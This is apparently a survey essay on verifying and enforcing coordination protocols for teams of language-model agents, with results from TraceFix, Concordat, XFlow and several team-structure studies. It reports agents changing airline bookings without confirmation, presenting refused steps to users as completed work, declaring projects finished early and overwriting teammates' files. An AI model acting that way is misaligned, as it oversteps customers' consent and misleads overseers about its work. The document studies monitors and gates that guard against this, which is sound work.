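Deriving each participant's part from one global description is older than language model agents. Session types describe the order of messages on a link, such as "send an integer, receive a yes or no, end". With multiparty session types, a developer writes a protocol for the whole group and derives a type for each participant. A type checker can then check each participant's program against its type.

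A type checker can't check a language model, though. Sikaroudi argues that a program must enforce the model's side of the protocol during the run. His software library, Concordat, does this by giving the model only the tools allowed in the current state. For instance, a refund agent can't propose a refund until it has verified the customer's identity. Before any run, the library checks that every state can be reached from the start and can lead to an ending. It also rejects a new version of an agent that can bypass the approval step of the version it extends.

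In the airline tests, Concordat's agent made no unconfirmed changes, but this result depends on how the program recognizes a confirmation. The program looks for words such as "yes", so it would also accept "yes, but not that one". A proof that the agent never acts without confirmation would have the same weakness, because it would use the program's definition of a confirmation rather than the customer's. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

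Bollig and colleagues limit the model further than Concordat, which lets a model choose which of the legal tools to call next. In a ZipperGen workflow, the model behind an ordinary action only supplies a value, and the agent's program determines what happens next. This makes the order of events easier to prove but leaves less room for a model to respond to something the developer didn't expect.

In choreographic programming, the global description is itself the program, and a compiler produces one program for each participant. ZipperGen belongs largely to this tradition. *Mech* (Qin, Peressotti and Montesi, 2026) gives the example of a shop that decides whether a customer should pay, receive a refund or do neither. The customer's program can't tell which branch the shop has chosen, so the shop sends it a label such as "pay" or "skip". In the paper's language, the programmer writes these labels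 into the choreography, whereas ZipperGen adds its control messages automatically. This is useful when a model writes the workflow and might leave one out.

Their work also shows why machine-checked proofs are worth the effort. When they tried to formalize the theory in Montesi's own 2023 textbook, they found that its rules for one kind of choice allowed deadlocks. They had to write new rules, and the resulting proof takes more than 40,000 lines of Lean.

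The language in Bollig and colleagues' proof can't express a choice that depends on which message arrives first, because each agent receives its messages in a fixed order. In one of their examples, a doctor is waiting for an X-ray and a blood test, and if the X-ray arrives first, the doctor decides at once whether the patient needs surgery. A payment team that acts on whichever of two Reviewers answers first would need a richer language.

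Qin and colleagues cover only synchronous communication, in which sender and receiver exchange a message in a single step. *A Principled Approach to Concurrency, Nondeterminism, and Asynchrony in Choreographies* (2026) proves deadlock-freedom for programs that make such choices while messages are still in transit. *Step in Tine* (2026) gives choreographies a guarantee that holds even when participants decide during the run which new processes to start. This setting is closer to a team whose Executor starts a Tester when it needs one.

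All of these proofs assume that participants run the programs they are given. That is reasonable if one company runs the whole team, but a buyer's agent can't control the software of a seller's agent. In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) ask why a self-interested agent would follow a protocol. Their example is a standard choreography in which a buyer sends a book's title, the seller replies with a price, and the buyer accepts if the price is within budget.

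In Pact, the developer replaces these fixed rules with free choices about what price to set and whether to buy, and declares what each agent values and which facts are uncertain, such as the book's quality. The protocol then corresponds to a game, and a solver can estimate how the agents would play it. A naive buyer treats a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charges a high price for any book. When the solver models a buyer who reasons further ahead, the price has less influence on whether the buyer accepts. Gopinathan and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they haven't yet given the language a formal semantics or proved that its translation into games is correct.

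### What remains unproved

Bollig and colleagues give a medical example that shows how much still depends on the models when the protocol is correct. Two models read a patient's notes and independently judge whether the patient has a condition such as sepsis. If they disagree, they exchange reasons and reconsider, up to a fixed number of rounds. The team returns the verdict they agree on, or "unknown" if they never agree.

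The workflow is deadlock-free, and its structure ensures that neither model sees the other's reasoning before giving its first verdict. The number of rounds is also limited, though this follows from the code that counts them, not from the theorem. None of this guarantees a correct diagnosis. Both models may be wrong, and they may even make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers, because they may have learned from similar texts.

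The same is true of the payment team, since a Reviewer that approves every plan satisfies the approval gate. The company can find out how well its Reviewer judges plans only by testing it, and the 3/*n* bound applies to those tests too. The proof narrows the testing, because the company no longer has to test whether the Executor waits for approval. Model checking and run-time monitors can cover some further properties, but they can't detect a bad review unless someone has defined what makes a review good.

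The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a call returns. If the Reviewer's model never answers, the Executor waits forever. Formally this isn't a deadlock, because the run could continue if the answer came. The company could put a time limit inside the review step and count silence as a rejection, so that the step always returns a value. The program would then have to discard any approval that arrived after the limit. Otherwise, a change already recorded as rejected might still go live. Bollig and colleagues leave time limits and late answers to future work.

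## Does a verified protocol hold once the agents run?

A proof about a protocol applies to a running team only if the agents follow the protocol. ZipperGen's agents have little room to deviate, because their models only supply values. But many developers want agents that choose their own tools and work around failed steps themselves. Suppose the payment company gives its agents this freedom and puts a verified protocol in their prompts. Following the protocol would still prevent deadlocks and unapproved changes, but the Executor's model may not follow it.

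*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a protocol before a run and enforces part of it during the run. The paper also reports how often teams still got stuck.

### From a task description to a checked protocol

TraceFix starts from a plain-language task description. A model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments) first writes a topology, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the links between them. A resource is either a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time, or a counter for a limited supply, such as eight biological samples. Each link has a direction and a list of permitted labels, such as "submit" or "revise". A program rejects a topology with basic errors, such as a link to an agent that doesn't exist.

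The model then writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a language that looks much like ordinary code. The steps are sending or receiving a message and acquiring or releasing a lock. Where an agent must make a judgment, the code contains an "either/or" choice. For instance, the Reviewer's code would send either "approve" or "revise", without specifying which is more likely.

Software translates the PlusCal code into TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, and a model checker called TLC searches it for faults. TLC begins at the starting state and follows every possible next step until it finds no new states. Each state records where each agent is in its code, which messages are waiting on each link, and who holds each lock. The search therefore covers every order in which the agents could act and both branches of every choice.

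Model checking can find a deadlock that doesn't show up in test runs. In one early protocol, a developer agent locks the code repository and then the build server, while a test-running agent locks them in the opposite order. If one agent gets both locks before the other starts, there is no deadlock. If each gets its first lock, both wait forever. The model checker TLC found this state, but none of nine runs with the flawed protocol ended in a deadlock. In the repaired protocol, each agent locks only one of the two.

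TLC checks four properties:

1. Two agents never hold the same lock.
2. The team never reaches a deadlock.
3. No agent finishes while it still holds a lock.
4. No messages are left unread when all the agents have finished.

If a property fails, TLC returns a counterexample, the list of steps that leads to the failure. The language model reads it, edits the PlusCal code and runs TLC again. TLC doesn't check that a run ends, because a reviewer may have good reasons to keep rejecting a draft.

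The search has to be finite, so TraceFix allows at most three unread messages on each link by default. TLC reports a violation if a protocol could exceed this limit, so the limit doesn't hide faults. But the number of agents is also fixed, so a result for four researchers doesn't extend to five. The projection theorem covers all well-typed workflows at once, but PlusCal can also express an agent that responds to whichever message arrives first.

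### A data analyst that finishes too early

In one of the hardest tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer judges the sections, and an editor assembles the paper. The topology has six locks and 17 links. TLC found a deadlock in the first protocol and returned a counterexample with 97 steps, which comes down to this:

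1. The analyst answers one data request from each researcher and finishes.
2. The reviewer tells the fourth researcher to revise.
3. The researcher sends the analyst a new data request and waits for the figures.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised section.
5. The editor waits for the reviewer's last approval.

Nobody will ever read the new request, so all three remaining agents are stuck. The fault is in how the analyst decides that its work is over. In simplified form, the model changed the analyst's code like this:

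```
before:
    repeat 4 times:
        receive a data request
        send the figures

after:
    while any researcher is unfinished:
        receive the next message from any researcher
        if it is a data request, send the figures
        if it says "finished", mark that researcher as finished
```

The reviewer had a similar fault because it counted approvals, and a second repair fixed that. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation. The payment team would have the same problem if its Reviewer finished after one verdict and the Planner then sent a revised plan.

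### Results before any agent runs

Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks in 16 families, including software builds, hospital consultations and chip manufacturing. Each family has an easy, a medium and a hard task. The first protocol passed TLC in 30 tasks (62.5%), and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. First-attempt passes fell with difficulty, from 14 of the 16 easy tasks to 4 of the 16 hard ones.

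Of the 29 repairs, 20 fixed deadlocks. In seven of these, an agent was waiting for only one message when a different one might arrive. In six, a central agent finished too early, as the data analyst did. All nine tasks that had locks but no messages passed on the first attempt, probably because the standard solution, acquiring locks in a fixed order, is well known. So the difficulty was in the messages, especially when agents could retry a step.

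TLC checked every final protocol in less than a minute, and usually in less than a second. Designing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average, a one-time expense that a company can spread over many runs.

The final pass rate was 100%, but five of the 29 repairs dealt with TLC running out of time by lowering the limit on unread messages or simplifying how agents retry. Simplifying retries changes the protocol that TLC checks, so the verified version may leave out behaviour that the task needs, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. In a later test with the default limit, TLC still ran out of time after five minutes on the hard version of the manufacturing task.

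### What the monitor lets through

Each running agent's prompt contains its verified PlusCal code and a list of the links and locks it may use. A monitor checks every attempt to send, receive, acquire or release, and rejects the attempt if the link, lock or label isn't in the topology. The program also makes an agent wait if another agent holds the lock it wants. The agents can use their other tools freely.

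The monitor accepts any number of operations in any order, as long as the topology permits each one. In the payment team, it would reject a message from the Planner to the Executor. But if the Reviewer sent "approve" before the plan had arrived, the monitor would accept it, because the link and the label are both declared. TLC verified the order of the steps, but at run time that order depends entirely on the agents following the prompt.

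A monitor can check order too. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in its code. *NEST* (2026) describes monitors of this kind for ordinary network programs. Its examples show that messages from different senders may arrive in an unexpected order, so the monitor has to accept either order and then narrow down what it will accept next. They also show that for some protocols the monitor would need an unlimited number of states.

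### Four ways to run the same tasks

Xia and colleagues ran all 48 tasks in simulations under four designs.

| Design | What the agents get | What the program enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | The protocol in their prompts, and tools for messages and locks | Only declared links, labels and locks |
| Prompt-only | The same tools, and prompts derived from the protocol | Only that a tool exists |
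| Mediator-enforced | A mediator program that handles all messages and locks for them | The coordination rules, with no possibility of a violation |
| Chat-only | A shared chat room, with no links, locks or protocol | No coordination rules |

The agents used one of two small OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini or the weaker gpt-5-nano. Some runs had one or two injected faults, such as a build that fails. The researchers repeated each setup three times, for a total of 48 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per design. In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress.

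| Design | Runs that met every objective | Average share of objectives met | Deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Prompt-only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Mediator-enforced | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Chat-only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run, so the agents often departed from the topology even with the protocol in their prompts. Without the monitor, more than twice as many runs got stuck. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained under the monitor to agents taking permitted steps in the wrong order.

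The mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but its teams met every objective in little more than half as many runs as the monitored teams. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator can't adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly, so some objectives stay unfinished. A monitored agent can try a different approach because the monitor doesn't restrict its ordinary tools. This explanation fits the large gap between the mediator's average score and its rate of full completion. But they also report that the ranking of the designs was stable across fault levels, including runs without injected faults, so tool failures may not be the whole explanation. Their mediator may also have been unusually rigid, and one with better branches for failed tools might do much better.

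With gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two designs. The monitor's rejections rose to 2,350. Enforcement therefore seems to matter more for weaker models, and it may matter less for models stronger than these two.

### What the comparison can and can't show

Both the prompt-only agents and the monitored agents had prompts derived from the verified protocol, so the difference between them shows the effect of the monitor, not of verification. Xia and colleagues, however, describe the smaller losses as a benefit of the verified protocol.

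To test verification separately, Xia and colleagues ran two protocols for each of 15 tasks, one that had failed TLC and one that had passed, with the same monitor and 270 runs in total. Deadlocks or livelocks occurred in 42 of the 135 runs with failed protocols (31.1%) and 19 of the 135 with passing ones (14.1%). The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when tools failed, because faults in how agents retry only matter if an agent has to retry. Verification helped most where TLC had found a deadlock. Results were mixed where TLC had run out of time, which would be consistent with simplifying a protocol removing useful behaviour.

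This is the paper's best evidence that checking a protocol helps real agents, even though they follow it imperfectly. But a proof about the protocol doesn't guarantee how the agents will behave, since about one run in seven still got stuck even though TLC had ruled out deadlock in every verified protocol.

The comparison with chat-only teams is much less informative. Those agents had no locks, so unsurprisingly three in five of their tool calls conflicted with another agent's use of a resource. A fairer test would give them locks but no protocol. Xia and colleagues also designed the tasks themselves and chose ones in which coordination is the main difficulty. They note that coding agents can often avoid the problem by working on separate copies of the files, which isn't possible with a laboratory instrument.

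Even on these tasks, a team isn't always better. One agent working alone cost about $0.10 per run, compared with $0.19 for a monitored team, but took roughly three times as long.

### Offering only the tools that are legal now

Sikaroudi's library, Concordat, enforces the order of steps, which TraceFix's monitor doesn't. A protocol in Concordat has a set of states, and *allowed*(*s*) is the set of actions that are legal in state *s*. On each turn, the library does the following:

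1. It computes *allowed*(*s*) for the current state.
2. It sends the model only those tools.
3. It runs the tool that the model calls and moves to the next state.
4. It adds a list of the actions that are now legal to the tool's result.

The model can make only one call at a time, so each call starts from the state the previous one left. If the model names a tool that isn't on offer, it gets an error and the tool doesn't run. Some steps are reserved for people, so the model can request an approval but only the application's approver can give it. In the payment team, the Executor's model would have only the tool for reading the configuration until the approval arrived. It would then also have the tool for changing the server.

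For the airline tests, Sikaroudi used a protocol with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The agent can look up information in both, but it can change bookings only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to "confirmed", and any other message moves it back.

When customers resisted confirming, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes with both Claude Haiku 5.5 and the older gpt-4.1 (in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1), while the Concordat agent made none with either model. In Sikaroudi's first set of Haiku runs under pressure, the Concordat agent tried to make a change before the customer said "yes" only once, and the library blocked it. So nearly all of the effect came from withholding the tools until the customer confirmed.

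With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 of 128 runs and the standard agent 112, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17). In 11 of the 13 runs where only the standard agent succeeded, it did so by making the change without the required permission, while the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human.

Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the Concordat agent's prompt, instructing it to restate the change and ask again instead of transferring the customer. With gpt-4.1 and the new prompt, the agent completed 22 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 for the standard agent. The model and the prompt both changed, so this doesn't show that the new sentences helped. But it seems plausible that they did, since withholding a tool prevents a wrong action but gives the model no instruction about what to do instead.

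The library and the score use the same test for a "yes", so the useful evidence is how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little the restriction reduced task success. The protocol doesn't connect a "yes" to a particular change, so after one "yes" the agent can use every tool that changes bookings until the customer writes again.

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes an airline conversation that shows how this could go wrong. An agent asks a customer to confirm a passenger's date of birth. The customer answers "Yes" and asks for the name to be updated, and the agent changes the booking without first describing the change and asking for confirmation. Concordat's word test would also have allowed the change. The XFlow system uses the state of a protocol to control tool calls and approvals, and in its version of the conversation, the agent asks separately whether to go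 ahead.

Enforcement code can also have bugs. Concordat lets an agent hand part of its budget to another agent, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing over work. Sikaroudi has fixed this.

### Withholding a tool or rejecting a call

A monitor rejects a wrong call after the model has decided to make it, and the model's next output may not take the rejection into account. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested a single agent on multi-step projects, using a gate that refused steps that were blocked, cancelled or already done. When one of the models learned of refusals only on the next turn, 70 of its 86 refused steps read to the user as completed work. When it was told in the same turn, none of its 89 refused steps did. In a version with real tools, the same model tried again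 after a refusal in 22 of 29 turns.

A rejection also has to be final. In an airline test, Zhang and colleagues tried a softer gate that returned a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. The agent received 30 warnings and repeated nine of the calls. Eight of those still broke a rule when they went through. The strict gate let through no calls that broke a rule.

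The strict gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no clear difference to a smaller model that attempted forbidden changes in only 3.5% of runs. A monitor can only help when the agent makes mistakes that the monitor can detect, which may also be why TraceFix's monitor helped more with the weaker model.

Li and colleagues found that enforcing rules with XFlow improved compliance more than task success. In telecom support with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of conversations that followed every rule rose from 63.7% to 100%, while task success was nearly perfect both with and without XFlow. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, compliance rose only from 77.2% to 82.5%, so 17.5% of conversations still broke at least one rule despite enforcement.

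One clear advantage of rejecting calls is that a program can examine what a call contains. Eight of the 33 calls that the strict airline gate refused had the wrong amount of compensation. Withholding the tool couldn't have prevented these, since the agent needed it to pay the right amount. Similarly, the Executor needs its server-changing tool to apply the approved plan, so only a check on the call itself can stop it from applying a different one.

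Manus, which makes an AI agent, advises against adding or removing tools during a run. The tool list usually comes near the start of the context, so changing it forces the model to reprocess everything after it. Models also make mistakes when earlier messages mention tools that are no longer listed. Manus instead keeps the list fixed and blocks the model from choosing forbidden tools, which requires some control over how the model generates text.

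Sikaroudi saw this confusion in his first live test, when a model distrusted an earlier result because the tool behind it was gone. He then added an explanation to the prompt and listed the legal actions after each result. Cost was less of a problem in his tests. With Haiku, the Concordat agent was slightly cheaper than the standard agent, perhaps because it sent fewer tool descriptions. It was about 11% more expensive with gpt-4.1, where its conversations were longer.

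Both methods fail if the rules are too strict or the program has the wrong state. When Zhang and colleagues inserted about two errors per run into their gate's records, success fell from 98% to 41%. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a guard that checks calls against a list of requirements, such as explicit confirmation, in 1,242 harmless conversations. The guard blocked 322 calls that the task had authorized. It allowed 175 of them later, once the agent had met the requirement, but never allowed the other 147. Those 147 calls were in 101 conversations, 100 of which failed. Withholding the tools under the same requirements would probably have blocked the same calls.

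In a team, withholding tools isn't enough, because another agent may change the state after the program has offered the tools. Suppose the Reviewer approves a change and then withdraws the approval while the Executor's model is still writing its call. The program has to check the state again when the call arrives. Concordat has such a check as a fallback, but Sikaroudi tested it only with single agents and leaves protocols for several agents to future work.

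A developer could combine the two systems, because TraceFix's verified code specifies which steps each agent may take next. A program could follow that code and offer each agent only the matching tools for messages and locks. This might prevent the deadlocks that occur when agents take permitted steps in the wrong order. But it would also make the team more like the mediator-enforced one, which got stuck least often but left more than half of its runs unfinished.

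## Does a declared structure improve or harm the work?

Teams may do poor work while following their protocol perfectly, or good work with few rules. Two papers from March 2026 report seemingly conflicting results on whether a declared structure helps, even though both tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, teams did better when the agents chose their own roles than when a coordinator assigned them. In the other, teams did better when a program assigned the tasks than when the agents chose them. However, the experiments changed different parts of the coordination structure.

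### Agents that choose their own roles

The best evidence for leaving roles open comes from Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026). She gave teams written tasks, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system, or settling a dispute over resources among a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief. A separate model gave each solution 1 to 4 points on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the total divided by 16.

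Dochkina compared four main protocols. The table shows scores from a pilot on the two hardest kinds of task, with eight agents based on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Protocol | How it works | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns a role and a phase to each of the others, which then work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The agents work in a fixed order; each reads the finished output of those before it, then picks a role or abstains | 0.724 |
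| Broadcast | All the agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide again after reading the announcements | 0.510 |
| Shared | The agents read a record of roles from earlier tasks, then all decide at once | 0.503 |

In a later test with 16 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Sequential protocol scored 0.875 and the Coordinator protocol 0.767, a difference of 14%. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the difference was about 12%.

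Dochkina concludes that developers should stop assigning roles in advance. But the winning protocol is a hybrid in which the program fixes the order of work and the agents choose only their roles and whether to take part. In the pilot, the centrally controlled Coordinator protocol beat both protocols that gave agents more autonomy, scoring 27% higher than the Shared protocol, in which the agents decided everything for themselves.

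Dochkina ran a more direct test, comparing free and fixed roles in teams of eight. With fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574. With free roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 (3.5% higher) and GLM-5 scored 0.519 (9.6% lower). Dochkina infers that only strong models benefit from choosing their roles, but this comparison covers just two models, and she reports no significance test for either difference.

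GLM-5's results also suggest that free roles aren't the main reason the Sequential protocol succeeds. GLM-5 did worse when it chose its own roles, yet it did 12% better with the Sequential protocol than with the Coordinator protocol. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different team sizes, but Dochkina herself attributes the protocol's success to what the agents can read. Each agent sees what its predecessors have done, rather than what they intend to do or what a coordinator has planned.

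The experiment has other limits. Dochkina is its only author, she invented the tasks, and no human checked the judge's scores. She acknowledges that the judge may score long answers too highly. She also switched the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between series of experiments, so scores from different series aren't comparable. The Sequential protocol is slow, because the sixteenth agent can't start until the other fifteen have finished.

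### Tasks assigned in advance

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for the opposite position. In its experiments, teams of one to five agents had to write 20 Python functions, each in its own file and with its own tests. The functions made up a mathematics library, a tool for analysing sales data, or a tool for drawing graphics. All the agents in a team used the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

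How much a team can speed up such a project depends on how many functions need other functions first. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speedup from *n* workers:

*S*(*n*) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that can be done in parallel, and speedup is the time one worker takes divided by the time the team takes. The researchers made three versions of each project, with *p* set to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. In the 0.9 version, 18 functions were independent of one another, while in the 0.2 version, 16 functions formed a chain in which each needed the one before. For five agents, Amdahl's law gives maximum speedups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2.

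In one experiment, a program divided the functions among the agents before they started, while in the other, the agents claimed functions for themselves. The median speedup was 1.36 with advance assignment and 0.88 with self-assignment, so the typical self-assigning team was slower than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests during the work was 4 with advance assignment and 19 with self-assignment. Both differences held for each of the three models.

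Self-assigning agents often interfered with one another's work. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. In other runs, agents overwrote their teammates' files. Self-assigning teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size (*r* = 0.483). They had more rounds in which agents wrote messages but finished nothing. One agent sent the same message, that it was still blocked, 13 rounds in a row.

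The program enforced some rules for both kinds of team. It locked a file while an agent was editing it and rejected claims on functions whose prerequisites were unfinished. So the experiment shows the effect of changing who assigns the tasks, not of replacing prompts with enforcement. The rules apparently left gaps, since the blocked agent also reported that the code for 11 later functions was already written.

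The comparison favours advance assignment in one respect. The program had a full list of the dependencies from the start, so it could give a whole chain of dependent tasks to a single agent without making any model calls. An agent in charge of a real project would have to work out the dependencies and might get them wrong.

In another respect, the results probably understate the problems with self-assignment. When a team ran out of rounds, the researchers repeated the run up to twice and excluded it if it still failed. They had to do this 91 times, always with self-assigning teams.

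Self-assignment did have one advantage, which was that agents could take over unfinished work from a slow teammate. The median wait for the slowest agent in a round was 1.42 seconds with self-assignment and 2.64 seconds with advance assignment. Agents with nothing left to do could waste tokens. In one run, an idle agent repeatedly asked for work and congratulated a busy teammate, and 45% of the replies contributed nothing.

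### How Cursor's agents stopped sharing a file

Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, had similar problems with much larger teams. Its first design gave all the agents equal status, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Each agent read a shared status file, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to keep two agents from taking the same task.

Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Even when the lock worked, agents had to wait for it, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then dropped the lock and instead rejected any update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went a long time without progress.

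The first failure is only weak evidence against self-assignment, because the locking rule was declared but not enforced. Carlini's agents also claimed their own tasks, but git rejected the second of two conflicting claims, and the agents produced a working compiler. The second failure is stronger evidence, because no agent took responsibility for the hard parts even though the program now rejected conflicting updates.

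Too much structure also caused problems. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a design in which a planner wrote a complete plan, an executor carried it out with workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the earlier problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the team couldn't change the plan partway through. Cursor then had one executor do the planning too. It sometimes stopped its workers, did their work itself, or declared the project finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once.

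In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project and can hand parts of it to sub-planners. Workers take tasks from the planners, work on their own copies of the code, and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and unexpected findings, so the planner can adjust. In a week-long test, agents working this way wrote most of a web browser and made up to about 1,000 commits per hour.

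Cursor also removed some controls. At one point, all work had to pass through an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. With hundreds of workers, this agent became a bottleneck. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the project, because many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

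This is a company's account of its own product research, which had no control group. Cursor changed its models, prompts and project instructions along with the structure, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding program. The descriptions of how particular designs failed are useful, but the account can't show how much of the improvement came from adding planners.

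### What each agent could read

Even a controlled comparison can mislead if the designs also give agents different information. Suppose the Reviewer in the payment company's linked version catches more bad changes than the Reviewer in its transcript version, but only the linked version's Reviewer can open the server's error log. Access to the log may explain the whole difference. To check, the company would need to run the transcript version with the log as well.

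Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recount a 2026 proof by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that a difference in results between two designs can't be attributed to coordination if the designs also differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length. By their analysis, this problem affects most published comparisons of multi-agent systems. Some newer studies try to avoid it. For example, *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares six multi-agent designs, including AutoGen and CAMEL, with a single agent that has the same inputs, tools and scoring rules.

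It is easy to give the teams being compared the same outside information, such as a log or a search tool. Keeping information from teammates the same is harder, because a coordination structure partly consists of rules about who reads whose messages. In Dochkina's Sequential protocol, each agent reads all the earlier outputs, while in the Coordinator protocol the agents work in parallel and can't read one another's. The experiment can therefore show which complete protocol scores higher, but not that free roles are the reason. Showing that would require a third team with assigned roles, whose agents work in the same fixed order and read the same outputs as the Sequential team.

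### Five designs with the same outside information

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to meet this standard with 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All were settled after the model's training data ended. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores 0.09.

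| Design | How it produces a forecast | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Ensemble | Three agents answer separately, and the program combines their forecasts | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | Agents criticise one another's forecasts and revise them | 0.170 | 36,015 |
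| Consensus | Agents revise until they nearly agree or run out of rounds | 0.181 | 15,113 |

None of the ten pairwise differences was statistically significant. The smallest *p*-value was 0.075, and the threshold after correcting for ten comparisons was 0.005. The researchers estimate that they would need roughly 400 to 500 questions to confirm that consensus is worse than the other designs, and more than 1,100 for most of the remaining pairs. The ensemble and the orchestrator were so close that even a million questions might not be enough to distinguish them.

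The designs differ more clearly in token use than in score. The pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble and scored slightly better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov deliberately let token use vary, since some designs need more messages than others. The pipeline's small lead, if it is real, could therefore come from extra computation instead of the order of its stages.

They also tried to predict each design's strengths and weaknesses from its specification, and by their own count three of five predictions held. They were clearly wrong about the orchestrator, whose probabilities they expected to match actual frequencies unusually well, but the match was among the worst.

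The study can't be used to determine whether declared structure helps, because a program enforces the structure in all five designs. None of the designs beat the market price, which had a Brier score of 0.152. The agents had no access to recent news, so a better structure may have had little to improve.

### Different changes, different answers

The studies look less contradictory when sorted by what they changed.

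| Comparison | What changed | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Dochkina, Sequential and Coordinator protocols | Who picks the roles, the order of work, and what each agent reads | Fixed order with self-chosen roles |
| Dochkina, free and fixed roles | Roles | Free roles with Claude Sonnet 4.6, fixed roles with GLM-5 |
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | Task assignment | Assignment in advance |
| Cursor's successive designs | Roles, task assignment, links, locks, models and prompts | Planners and workers |
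| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Links, order, decision authority and aggregation | No clear winner |

None of these comparisons isolates enforcement. Xia and colleagues' test of monitored and prompt-only agents comes closest, and it favoured the monitor.

The two papers from March could therefore both be right. A program could decide which agent works on which file and in what order, while each agent chooses whether to approach the work as a security analyst or a database engineer. The papers also measure different things. Dochkina's judge scores the quality of a written solution. A second agent with the same idea may add little to that solution, but it does no damage. Mieczkowski and colleagues measure time and failed tests in a shared codebase, where a second agent with the same idea may overwrite the first one's work.

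### The kind of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons across tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, with 260 combinations in total. All the designs had the same tools and prompts and a matched budget, so a larger team had fewer steps per agent. The table shows the average success rate of single agents on four benchmarks, and how much higher or lower the teams' rates were in relative terms.

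| Task | Single agent | Agents that never communicate | Orchestrator | Peers that debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On financial analysis and crafting, choosing between an orchestrator and peers made much less difference than choosing between a team and a single agent. Several agents can research different parts of a financial analysis at the same time, while crafting is a short chain of steps. In one crafting example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to make the object. The team's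 messages used up a budget that the single agent could use for the task. This fits Amdahl's law, which allows little speedup when each step depends on the one before.

The researchers also report that teams without communication amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with an orchestrator by only 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. When the researchers instead divided a team's failure rate by a single agent's, the ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3.

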